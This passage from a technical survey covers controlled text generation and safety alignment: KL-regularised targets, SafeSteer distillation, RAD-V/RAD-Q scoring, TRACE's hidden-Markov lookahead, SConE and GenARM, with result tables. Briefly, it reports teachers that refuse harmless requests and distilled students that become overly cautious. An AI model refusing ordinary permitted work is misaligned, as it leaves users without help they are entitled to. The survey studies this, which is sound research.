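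If the reward is the label, 1 or 0, then π* is the exponential tilt applied to whole texts. When 39 percent of texts are acceptable at the start, τ = 0.1 gives a target in which over 99.99 percent are. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that as τ shrinks to zero, the target approaches the posterior that the product rule produces.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target and approximating it are separate decisions. Reweighting and fine-tuning then differ only in how they approximate the target. Apart from the ordinary training loss, the same is true of reinforcement learning and the method of Meng and colleagues. Reinforcement learning uses a single score per finished text, while their method uses a target probability for every candidate token, which requires estimating h first.

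Without the KL penalty, the argument fails, because any model that writes only top-scoring texts is optimal, including one that writes the same text every time. Meng and colleagues describe their baseline as plain policy gradient and mention no such penalty, so they probably didn't test the version that approximates a posterior. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early.

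The direction of the divergence matters even when the target is right. KL(π‖π*) is large when the model writes texts that are very unlikely under the target, but small when it only leaves out some of the target's texts. Kruszewski and colleagues show the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made a single attempt much more likely to succeed. But with 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one, which wrote the same proof 16 times on one problem. Training towards the posterior with a divergence closer to KL(π*‖π) solved the most problems in 256 attempts, but improved first-attempt success less.

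Meng and colleagues' penalty, KL(p‖q), has the same direction as the one in reinforcement learning, so it could also reduce variety, but they report no measure of variety.

### Distilling a safety distribution in 2026

Fine-tuning towards a token distribution has since become common as on-policy distillation. A student model writes a text, a teacher model provides its next-token distribution at each position, and the student learns to match those distributions. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) finds that training on the student's own texts transfers safety better than training on the teacher's.

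The teacher is usually not a posterior. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with additional safety context. The target in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer in form to that of Meng and colleagues, because it is the teacher's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β).

The closest safety work with detailed results is *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026). Its teacher is the base model with a fixed "refusal direction" added to the hidden state at every token, which makes it refuse both harmful and harmless requests. *SafeSteer* finds the 50 tokens whose probability rises most consistently when this direction is added, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The student then answers 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares the student with the teacher on those 50 tokens only.

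| Model | Attack success, before | After | General ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, averaged over seven test sets. The method worked well on the Qwen models but did little for Llama-3-8B, where a competing method reached an attack success of 2.49 percent. All four models were fairly safe to begin with, and the method needs a model that can already refuse harmful requests.

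Restricting the loss to 50 tokens protected general ability. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on a mathematics test and a programming test fell from 44.92 to 41.05. The restriction also changes which student probabilities minimize the loss. A sum over part of the vocabulary isn't a true KL divergence, and this one is smallest when the student gives each of the 50 tokens 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the teacher's probability. This lower target may help, because the teacher refuses everything. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to 1, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.21 percent, but general ability dropped by three points.

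A preference head would be a more selective teacher, since it barely changes the base probabilities where all continuations are safe. A teacher that favours refusal everywhere can train the student to do the same. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher given written safety principles shifts towards short, overly cautious answers, and that minimising KL(student‖teacher) makes the student's answers even narrower.

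## RAD-V and RAD-Q (2023–2025): the cost and limits of scoring all tokens at once

FUDGE runs its classifier on each candidate token, while DIRECTOR and NADO score the whole vocabulary in one pass from a single hidden state. For a 100-token text with 20 candidates at each step, FUDGE needs 2,000 passes through the scoring model, and the one-pass design needs 100. But a one-pass head can't produce every combination of scores.

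Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, worked out this limit and tested whether it matters in practice. They started from the per-candidate method in Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), which they call RAD-V, and they call their own one-pass version RAD-Q. The names come from reinforcement learning, where V scores a situation and Q scores an action taken in it.

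### RAD-V: one pass per candidate

RAD-V's scoring model is GPT-2 Small with its output head replaced by a layer that produces a single number. It trains on texts with graded labels between 0 and 1. For a text of l tokens, the loss is

L = Σ t × (r_t − label)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the score after t tokens. In a four-token text, the prefixes get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the longest prefixes count most. As in FUDGE, every prefix has the label of the whole text, and the best score for a prefix is an average over the texts that begin with it. But short texts get extra weight in this average. At the second token, a four-token text counts 5.5 times as much as a ten-token one.

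During generation, the program scores the 20 or 50 most likely tokens, adds β times each score to the token's logit, and drops the rest. This is the exponential tilt, not the product rule. Deng and Raffel used β values from 10 to 300 in their main tests. At β = 100, a score advantage of 0.05 multiplies a token's odds by about 148.

Tilting each step also differs from tilting whole texts. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯* that tilting whole texts requires averaging exp(β × label) over the possible endings, rather than computing exp(β × average label). Suppose labels are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and β = 100. The exact rule then gives a token with h = 1 twice the weight of a token with h = 0.5, while RAD-V's rule gives it e⁵⁰ times the weight.

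RAD-V stores the scoring model's internal states for the prefix, so at each step it processes only one new token per candidate. Scoring 20 candidates at each step of a 100-token generation therefore means processing 2,000 tokens instead of about 101,000. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD-V still multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 when the base model is GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 with the much larger LLaMA 65B.

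The detoxification test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. The table gives the toxicity of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perspective API scored toxicity, and a larger GPT-2 model measured perplexity.

| Method | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
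|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| RAD-V, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD-V, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

The RAD-V rows use only 20 candidates, which in itself helps keep perplexity low. With 50 candidates, perplexity at β = 50 was 17.6. The reinforcement-learning figures come from earlier work that used an older version of Perspective API.

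RAD-V was less effective with LLaMA 65B, where it added the least computation relative to the model's own. At β = 100, the worst toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232, compared with 0.148 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect that the scorer misjudged some texts because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text into tokens differently.

### Why a one-pass head has a limit

Imagine a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, where each entry is the score of that token after that prefix. RAD-Q computes an entry as

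score(v|s) = u(s)·w + u(s)·We(v)

Here u(s) is the hidden state, a list of d numbers, and e(v) is a list of d numbers that represents token v. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The weights w and W are learned. The first term is a baseline score for the prefix, and the second is how much token v changes that score.

In both terms, u(s) multiplies something that doesn't depend on the prefix, so every row of the table is a weighted sum of the same d rows, with weights given by the hidden state. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built this way, so RAD-Q's table has a rank of at most d. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while the table has about 50,000 columns. Training can't remove this limit, but RAD-V avoids it because the candidate token passes through all the network's layers together with the prefix.

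Troshin and colleagues give an example in which a low rank isn't enough. A text mentions one person, and the label depends on whether the full name is allowed (1) or blocked (0). With three invented first names and surnames, the table could look like this, where a question mark means that the training data don't contain the pair:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | ? | ? |
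| Bruno | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever numbers replace the question marks, the determinant of this table is the product of its diagonal, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Because the determinant is not zero, the table has full rank, which is 3. The same pattern with 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames has rank 1,000, more than a 768-number hidden state can produce. The label depends on the first name and surname together. If each surname had the same score after every first name, all rows would be identical and the rank would be 1.

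In a test with 1,024 names, RAD-V fitted the known entries with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. Only 1,024 of the 524,800 known entries are 1. If all the entries count equally, a model with an error of 0.0001 could score about 50 of the allowed names as fully blocked.

The limit applies to a linear head's raw outputs. DIRECTOR passes these through a sigmoid, which can raise the rank. For first name i and surname j, outputs of c × (j − i + ½) have rank 2, and with a large c the sigmoid turns them into almost exactly the right label for every known pair. This works because the example is so regular. For a random list of allowed and blocked pairs, the required rank still grows as the list gets longer.

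### How much rank do the data need?

To test whether RAD-V uses its extra freedom, Troshin and colleagues took random prefixes from the training texts, scored every vocabulary token after each one, and calculated the rank of the resulting table. The rank stayed below 768 for both toxicity and sentiment. The calculation ignores components smaller than about 0.6 percent of the largest one (the cutoff for 32-bit numbers and 50,000 columns), so it could miss weak patterns that depend on context.

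They also asked what rank the training labels require. The toxicity labels come from Jigsaw, a set of 2 million online comments, and the sentiment labels from Amazon product reviews. Each text fills in only one entry per row, and most of the table stays empty. The question is then how well a table of a given rank can match the entries that are known. An algorithm that fills in incomplete tables gave these mean squared errors:

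| Rank | Jigsaw | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every score is zero) | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 512 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 768 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

The algorithm processed only prefixes with at least two different next tokens. The remaining rows, with one known entry each, together add only one to the rank, because each can repeat its known value in every column. The ranks in the table include this addition.

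RAD-Q's form can therefore fit the labels almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the data are sparse. A hidden state of 768 numbers can match any 768 known entries in its row, as long as the tokens' lists of numbers are varied enough. The required rank can exceed 768 only if some prefixes occur with more than 768 different next tokens, and few prefixes longer than a word or two are likely to do so in comments and reviews. The complete table, with the true preference probability in every entry, could have a much higher rank.

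### RAD-Q against RAD-V

Troshin and colleagues trained one version of RAD-Q on the original labels and distilled another from RAD-V, training it to reproduce RAD-V's scores on the training texts. Both versions had a penalty that pulls the scores of randomly chosen tokens towards the baseline for the prefix, so that unfamiliar tokens are treated as average. DIRECTOR pulls them towards 0.5 instead.

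The toxicity test was the same as Deng and Raffel's. For sentiment, GPT-2 Large continued 2,500 negative, 5,000 neutral and 2,500 positive openings of web texts, and a classifier judged whether each continuation was positive. The table shows the worst toxicity at β = 200 and the share of positive continuations after negative openings. For sentiment, I matched settings with similar success rates because the same β affects scorers differently.

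| Scorer | Worst toxicity | Perplexity | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 0.115 | 15.0 | 43.9% | 17.4 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 0.117 | 15.8 | 43.6% | 15.7 |
| RAD-Q, from labels | 0.113 | 25.3 | 43.2% | 20.1 |

The distilled version nearly matched RAD-V on toxicity and beat it on sentiment. The version trained on labels matched RAD-V under mild steering, with a worst toxicity of 0.185 and a perplexity of 12.3 at β = 50. However, its perplexity rose much faster as steering got stronger. Troshin and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because RAD-V gives one consistent score for each prefix and token, whereas the raw labels for a short prefix often conflict.

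At β = 200, 0.5 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation with the distilled version, compared with 0.2 percent for RAD-V, a difference that is not visible in the averages. The rank limit is probably not the cause, since the version trained on labels has the same limit and also scored 0.2 percent.

Distilled RAD-Q again stayed close to RAD-V with LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a scorer that uses the same tokens. Replacing the linear head with a small non-linear network made almost no difference on toxicity, which also suggests that rank wasn't limiting RAD-Q.

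RAD-Q was faster per token on a single graphics card, and its scoring model processes one token per step regardless of the number of candidates. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the time saved by another one-pass scorer when a Llama model with 1 billion parameters summarised 100 Reddit posts. Three methods that scored 10 candidates separately needed about 600 scorer calls per summary and took 29 to 32 minutes in total. The one-pass method needed 53 calls per summary and took 5 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without steering. It also earned a higher average reward, 2.05 compared with at most 1.56. But Rashid and colleagues train the scorer to rate a prefix by its best possible ending instead of its average ending, so the higher reward may come from this training rather than the one-pass design.

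### Preferences that depend on context

Toxicity and sentiment are easy cases for a low-rank table because many words are insulting or positive in almost any context. RAD-V's own table had a low rank on both tasks, so they didn't test whether RAD-Q could approximate a high-rank one. Troshin and colleagues say that some patterns of toxicity may need a higher rank, and they warn against making the one-pass design the default. A rule about which drugs are safe together, for example, is more like the list of names than a list of insults, because whether a drug is safe depends on the others already mentioned.

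A one-pass head may not learn the right scores even if it can represent them, because most of the table has no labels, as with DIRECTOR. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that a per-candidate scorer is easier to train when the vocabulary is large, because it outputs only one number for each text. The per-candidate design did better in their experiments and in those of Zhou and colleagues on mathematical reasoning.

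In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured some entries directly. Their label was whether a solution to a mathematics problem reaches the correct answer, which depends heavily on context. They chose 500 prefixes, mostly at points where Qwen3-1.7B's next-token prediction was very uncertain, appended each plausible candidate, and had the model finish each resulting solution 128 times. The share of correct answers estimates h(v|s). Measuring 2,715 entries took about 350,000 solutions, which is why nobody measures a whole table this way.

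They then trained simple linear readouts to predict which candidates do better than others after the same prefix. One used the model's activations after it had processed the candidate. Another used the activations from before the candidate, multiplied entry by entry with the candidate's vector in the output head, which is a special case of RAD-Q's formula. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 50, the best readout using activations from after the candidate scored 58.7, and one using activations from before it scored 59.2. The one-pass form therefore did no worse here, but both scores are only modestly better than guessing. Simple readouts of a frozen model also can't show how well a full per-candidate scorer would do after training on the same labels.

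A compromise is to run the large network once per step and a small non-linear network once per candidate. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) does this for a model that recommends products by generating short codes. Its scoring head combines stored information about the earlier codes with each candidate and outputs a probability. The linear rank limit doesn't apply to such a head, and scoring each candidate takes far less compute than a full pass. However, a vocabulary of product codes is much simpler than that of ordinary text.

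## TRACE (2025): calculating the preference probability instead of learning it

GeDi, FUDGE, DIRECTOR and NADO all train a network to predict the label of a finished text, so each new label requires more training. TRACE, which Weng and colleagues developed at UCLA, calculates the preference probability instead. For this calculation only, it replaces the language model with a much simpler one, for which a program can sum over all possible continuations exactly.

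### Why exact lookahead is out of reach

Even with a vocabulary of three tokens, a text has 9 possible continuations of two tokens, 59,049 of ten tokens and about 3.5 billion of twenty tokens.

A program could avoid listing every continuation if it could reuse computation across them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to this. A transformer's next-token distribution depends on every earlier token, so once two continuations differ in one early word, the program must compute the rest of each separately. The classifier that judges the text is usually a neural network too, and there is no known way to update its score for a prefix by processing only one more token.

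A shortcut is also unlikely. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, note that the problem is often intractable even when the label only requires a certain word at the end of a sentence. They rely on a proof from the 1990s. According to Weng and colleagues, that proof often rules out even a good approximation.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text by moving between a fixed number of states. Each state has its own probabilities for the next token and the next state, and at each step the model draws a token and then moves to a new state. The states are "hidden" because a reader sees only the tokens. Unlike a transformer's hidden state, an HMM state is one item on a finite list.

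An HMM's future output depends only on its current state. Two prefixes that lead to the same state have the same probabilities for every continuation, so a program can do its calculations about the continuation once per state and reuse the results. This also makes HMMs poor at generating text, since a few thousand states can't record much of what came before, so TRACE uses the language model to generate the text.

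Zhang and colleagues fit an HMM to a particular language model by sampling texts from that model and maximising their probability under the HMM. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM. NADO also trains on the language model's own samples, but fitting the HMM requires no labels, so the same HMM can be reused with any label chosen later.

Zhang and colleagues used HMMs to make GPT-2 include given keywords every time. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the method to any rule that a finite automaton can check. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter HMM beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such rules. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds rules that need a stack, the kind of memory used to match nested brackets. TRACE was designed for properties such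 as toxicity that have no such rule.

### The calculation

TRACE also needs a classifier simple enough to include in the sum. The classifier gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to get the probability that the text has the label. An insult might have a weight of 0.1 and most other words a weight near 1.

Let B_k(z) be the average product of the next k weights when the HMM is in state z. With no tokens left, B₀(z) = 1. Otherwise,

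B_k(z) = Σ P(z′|z) × a(z′) × B_{k−1}(z′)

The sum runs over all possible next states z′, and a(z′) is the average weight of a token from state z′. This is the backward recursion that was infeasible for a transformer, but here each round computes only one number per state. The program runs the recursion once per label, before generating any text.

During generation, the program keeps track of how likely each state is, given the tokens so far. The estimate for a candidate v with k tokens still to come is

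h(v|s) ∝ w(v) × Σ P(z|s,v) × B_k(z)

The weights of the tokens already written multiply every candidate's estimate equally, so they cancel in the product rule.

This example uses invented numbers. The HMM has two states, which I call friendly and hostile, though the states of a trained HMM have no names. The weights are 1 for "thanks", 1 for "well" and 0.1 for "idiot".

| | Friendly state | Hostile state |
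|---|---|---|
| Writes "thanks" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Writes "well" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Writes "idiot" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Next state is friendly | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Next state is hostile | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The average weight is 1 in the friendly state and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 in the hostile one. The recursion then takes two rounds:

- One token left: B₁(friendly) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.955, and B₁(hostile) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64.
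- Two tokens left: B₂(friendly) = 0.9 × 1 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.895, and B₂(hostile) = 0.2 × 1 × 0.955 + 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.473.

Suppose the prefix is "Oh," and the next token is equally likely to come from either state. "Thanks" can come only from the friendly state and "idiot" only from the hostile one. "Well" comes from the friendly state with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.444, so its estimate is 0.444 × 0.895 + 0.556 × 0.473 = 0.660. With two more tokens to follow, the result is:

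| Next token | p | h | p × h | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.3 | 0.895 | 0.268 | 0.441 |
| well | 0.5 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 0.543 |
| idiot | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

"Thanks" and "well" have the same weight, but "well" has a lower h because it more often leads to an insult. Weng and colleagues give a similar example. After "It's a pain", the word "in" is harmless, but "the ass" often follows it, so TRACE favors "to".

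Listing all nine continuations would give the same h. For twenty tokens, the program would run twenty rounds of the recursion instead of listing 3.5 billion continuations.

### Detoxification

Weng and colleagues fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to 10 million samples from GPT-2 Large. The HMM has about 220 million parameters, more than a quarter as many as GPT-2 Large. They then fitted the token weights to Perspective API scores. They tested on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, as Deng and Raffel had, and repeated the test on 1,000 prompts with Gemma-2B. DPO (direct preference optimization) fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse texts, and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They again measured variety by counting different two-word sequences.

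| Method | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B, unsteered | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 | 0.86 |
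| DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 | 0.86 |

The comparison with DPO is the most reliable, because Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves. TRACE produced less toxic text than DPO on both models and kept nearly all of the variety. GPT-4o-mini rated TRACE's Gemma texts slightly less fluent than DPO's (3.72 against 3.94 on a scale of 1 to 5).

The GeDi, FUDGE and PPO figures come from earlier papers, and Perspective API has changed since some of them appeared. Deng and Raffel's figure for GeDi's worst toxicity was only 0.242, so TRACE's lead over the older methods is probably smaller than it looks. Their own RAD-V did almost as well as TRACE for a similar rise in perplexity, and stronger steering lowered its toxicity further.

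### What made the steering work

Without a further adjustment, TRACE lowered the worst toxicity only from 0.385 to 0.353, probably because Perspective scores are graded. A text with a toxicity of 0.6 has a non-toxicity of 0.4, so even an exact product rule would keep 40 percent of its weight.

Weng and colleagues therefore transform the scores before fitting the classifier. They multiply the log-odds of non-toxicity by 10, add 3 and convert the result back to a probability. A non-toxicity of 0.2 becomes about 0.00002 and one of 0.8 becomes almost exactly 1, so the transformed scores are close to yes-or-no labels. This change alone lowered the worst toxicity to 0.187.

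A similar transformation of h during generation brought it to 0.163. For small h, the transformation is nearly a power, so it works as the steering strength. Users can change it without refitting anything.

### Speed, characters and combined labels

Sampling the texts took about 18 hours on one graphics card, and fitting the HMM took another 2. After that, a new label takes at most 10 seconds, compared with 5 hours for GeDi.

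Generation with TRACE took about 1.2 times as long as without steering. Weng and colleagues reported 1.1 times in an earlier version, for one text at a time. The overhead can be much larger. When Dang and colleagues combined HMMs with formal rules on Llama-3.1-8B, generation took 3.1 times as long with 1,024 states and 10.2 times as long with 16,384. Their calculation also has to track the rule, and they generated 16 texts at once, which makes the language model itself very fast per token. TRACE's 20 percent overhead may therefore not hold on a busy server, which also generates many texts at once.

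The short fitting time makes many labels practical. Weng and colleagues fitted classifiers for 76 characters, from Abraham Lincoln to Thor, in about three seconds each, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs per character and an HMM with 256 states. On GPT-2 Large, TRACE scored higher than a prompt describing the role for most characters. This is weak evidence of good role-play because the same classifier did both the steering and the scoring, and GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions. When asked to define freedom as Thor, Gemma-2B with TRACE began, "Loki, the son of Odin, reminds of what it is to have freedom". The classifier gives higher scores to words that Thor would use, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

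Two labels can be combined without new training. If the program multiplies each token's two weights and then runs the recursion, it gets the probability that a text has both labels. This works for cases like the brief and polite reply, where multiplying two separate forecasts gives the wrong probability. It assumes only that the labels are independent once the whole text is known. Weng and colleagues also describe multiplying the two forecasts, which requires the stronger assumption that the labels are independent given only the text so far.

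They tested the combination of political and non-toxic text on GPT-2 Large:

| Steering | Worst toxicity | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 0.379 | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |

Each label worked about as well combined with the other as it did alone. The two were not strongly correlated in the test data, so they were fairly easy to combine.

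### Where the approximation went

The sum is exact for the HMM, but the language model writes the text, so the estimate is wrong wherever the two would continue differently. This error can lower accuracy. When Dang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write database queries, blocking invalid tokens alone gave 59.8 percent correct answers from a single draft, and adding the HMM's forecasts lowered this to 56.2 percent. With four drafts, reweighted to correct for the HMM's errors, the HMM version did better, at 67.9 against 65.4 percent.

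The classifier is also an approximation. It multiplies token weights together, so it ignores word order, and since no weight exceeds 1, a later word can never raise the product after an earlier word has lowered it. "Shoot" has the same weight before "the film" as before "the hostages". On toxicity, the best classifier of this form had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network.

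Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, found a more specific problem with the original HMM. Raising the steering strength from 1 to 5 increased perplexity from 36.7 to 206.6. One cause was the end-of-text state, which the HMM never leaves. Nothing toxic can follow it, so its expected non-toxicity is 1, compared with an average of 0.069 over all states. This made stopping look about 14 times as safe as continuing. With the original HMM, 6.5 percent of the texts had three words or fewer.

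An exact h would also slightly favor stopping, but not by a factor of 14, because most of GPT-2's texts are harmless. The form of the classifier probably contributes to the error. If every token has an average weight of 0.92, the product over 32 tokens is 0.07, however harmless the text is. This factor would cancel if it applied to all candidates, but it doesn't apply to the end marker.

Liu and colleagues blame the way the HMM was trained. Fitting it to sampled texts penalises it for making them too improbable, but not too probable. They instead trained HMMs to match the language model's log-probability for each text, which penalises both errors. Fitting unseen text better evidently does not always make an HMM better for steering. Among HMMs with 512 states, the one that best fitted unseen text gave a perplexity of 7,355 when used for steering, while the one trained on log-probabilities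 gave 27.3 with almost the same toxicity.

### Keeping the neural classifier

Ahmed and colleagues make the opposite trade-off in SConE. They keep a full neural classifier, which they call a verifier, and approximate its average score around a single sampled continuation. The method suits labels that depend on the whole sentence. In their example, "he's got some attitude!" is snarky, though no single word makes it so.

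For each of the most likely next tokens, the program does the following:

1. It drafts one continuation with ModernBERT, a small model that fills in blanked-out words. This is faster than having the language model write it.
2. At each position in the draft, it works out which other tokens would fit, given the rest of the draft. It treats the positions as independent, which defines a distribution over similar texts.
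3. It averages the embeddings of these texts. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the verifier.
4. It runs the verifier once on the draft and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as the embedding changes.

The estimate is then

h(v|s) ≈ score of draft + gradient · (average embedding − embedding of draft)

If the draft scores 0.7 and the gradient implies a drop of 0.1 between the draft's embedding and the average embedding, the estimate is 0.6. The approximation is linear, so it works best when the score changes smoothly. It can fail when one word sharply changes the score, or when the draft is unlike most of the texts that could follow.

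The printed algorithm also differs from the product rule because it applies a softmax to the estimates before multiplying them by the base probabilities. This amounts to an exponential tilt of strength 1.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters on 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and generated 10 continuations for each. Without steering, 37.3 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Picking the best of several finished texts reduced this to 2.8 percent and SConE reduced it to 0.3 percent, with similar perplexity (15.5 and 14.9, respectively). The difference was larger when they steered towards toxicity, which is rarer after a harmless prompt. SConE succeeded on 93.8 percent of prompts, compared with 62.5 percent for picking the best text.

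With a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, SConE raised the average positive-sentiment score from 57.1 to 93.1. Its lead over picking the best generated text is unclear because, for the least positive of ten reviews, the results table gives a lead of 69 points but the accompanying text gives about 14. In all these tests, the same verifier steered and graded the generated text.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare SConE with TRACE or any other method that reweights tokens. SConE needs no training for a new label if a verifier already exists, but it has to draft a continuation and run the verifier for every candidate at every step, whereas TRACE does most of its computation before generation starts.

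## GenARM and CLIPer (2024–2026): per-token scores for users' preferences

The systems so far learn from texts that are each labeled or scored individually, for example as toxic or polite. Much of the data about what users like instead records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Such a comparison doesn't show whether either answer was good or which words decided the choice, so turning it into a score for every candidate token takes further assumptions.

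### Learning a reward from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each answer a number, its reward r. The chance that an answer wins a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid. Two answers with equal rewards have an even chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training lowers −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over many compared pairs. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so an answer with a reward of 2 should usually beat one with a reward of 0 but isn't necessarily good.

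A reward model is typically a transformer with an extra layer that outputs a single score, according to Wu's 2025 survey, *Sailing by the Stars*. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, uses such a model directly for steering. At each step, it appends each of the 10 most likely tokens to the prefix, scores the results with the reward model and uses the scores to apply an exponential tilt.

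But the reward model was trained only on complete answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry training on complete answers does not constrain the scores of unfinished ones. For example, a model could give every unfinished answer a reward of 0 and every finished one the right reward. Its training loss would be perfect, but it would influence only the last token. A real network is less extreme because it generalizes from complete texts to partial ones, but its training doesn't ensure that those partial scores are correct.

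### GenARM: a reward that is a sum over tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward out of token scores from the start. Their scorer is a second language model, whose next-token distribution I write as g(v|s). The reward of an answer is the sum of the logarithms of g for its tokens, which is the log-probability that the scorer would write the whole answer. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this reward:

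L = −log σ( b × [log g(winner) − log g(loser)] )

The constant b sets how far apart the scorer's probabilities for two answers must be to predict a given win rate. If the scorer gives one answer a probability of 0.04 and the other 0.01, then with b = 1 it predicts that the first wins 80 percent of the time. With b = 0.05, the value in the main experiment, the same probabilities predict only 52 percent, and a prediction of 80 percent requires one answer to be about a trillion times as probable as the other. Training with a small b therefore pushes the two probabilities much further apart.

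During generation, the program multiplies the two models' distributions and rescales:

q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s) × g(v|s)^β

Xu and colleagues use a steering strength of β = 1 in their main test. One pass through each model scores every token. Both models must use the same vocabulary.

The loss depends only on each answer's total score, so how that total is divided among the tokens depends largely on how the network generalizes. The resulting token scores seem sensible. A scorer trained on harmlessness comparisons gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a harmless answer, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful one.

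### What the scores mean

The formula looks like the product rule, but g's values must sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so they aren't preference probabilities. If three candidate words would each almost certainly lead to a polite text, a preference head should score all three near 1, while g can give them only about a third each. It would give them the same scores if all three were equally risky. With thousands of acceptable candidates, each score is tiny. A program therefore can't use g to block every token below some level of safety, or to detect that a prefix is likely to end badly.

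The lost scale doesn't affect the choice of next token, because a common factor cancels. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be expressed exactly by a distribution g over whole answers, where g(answer) = exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all answers. Multiplying the base model's probability for a *whole answer* by this g gives the intended target. GenARM instead multiplies and rescales at every token, following earlier work on combining language models. This gives different probabilities from the intended target, which does affect the choice of token.

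In this invented example, there are only four possible texts and the steering strength is 1:

| Text | Base model | Scorer | Target (whole texts) | GenARM's rule (each token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly," then an insult | 0.495 | 0.05 | 0.163 | 0.458 |
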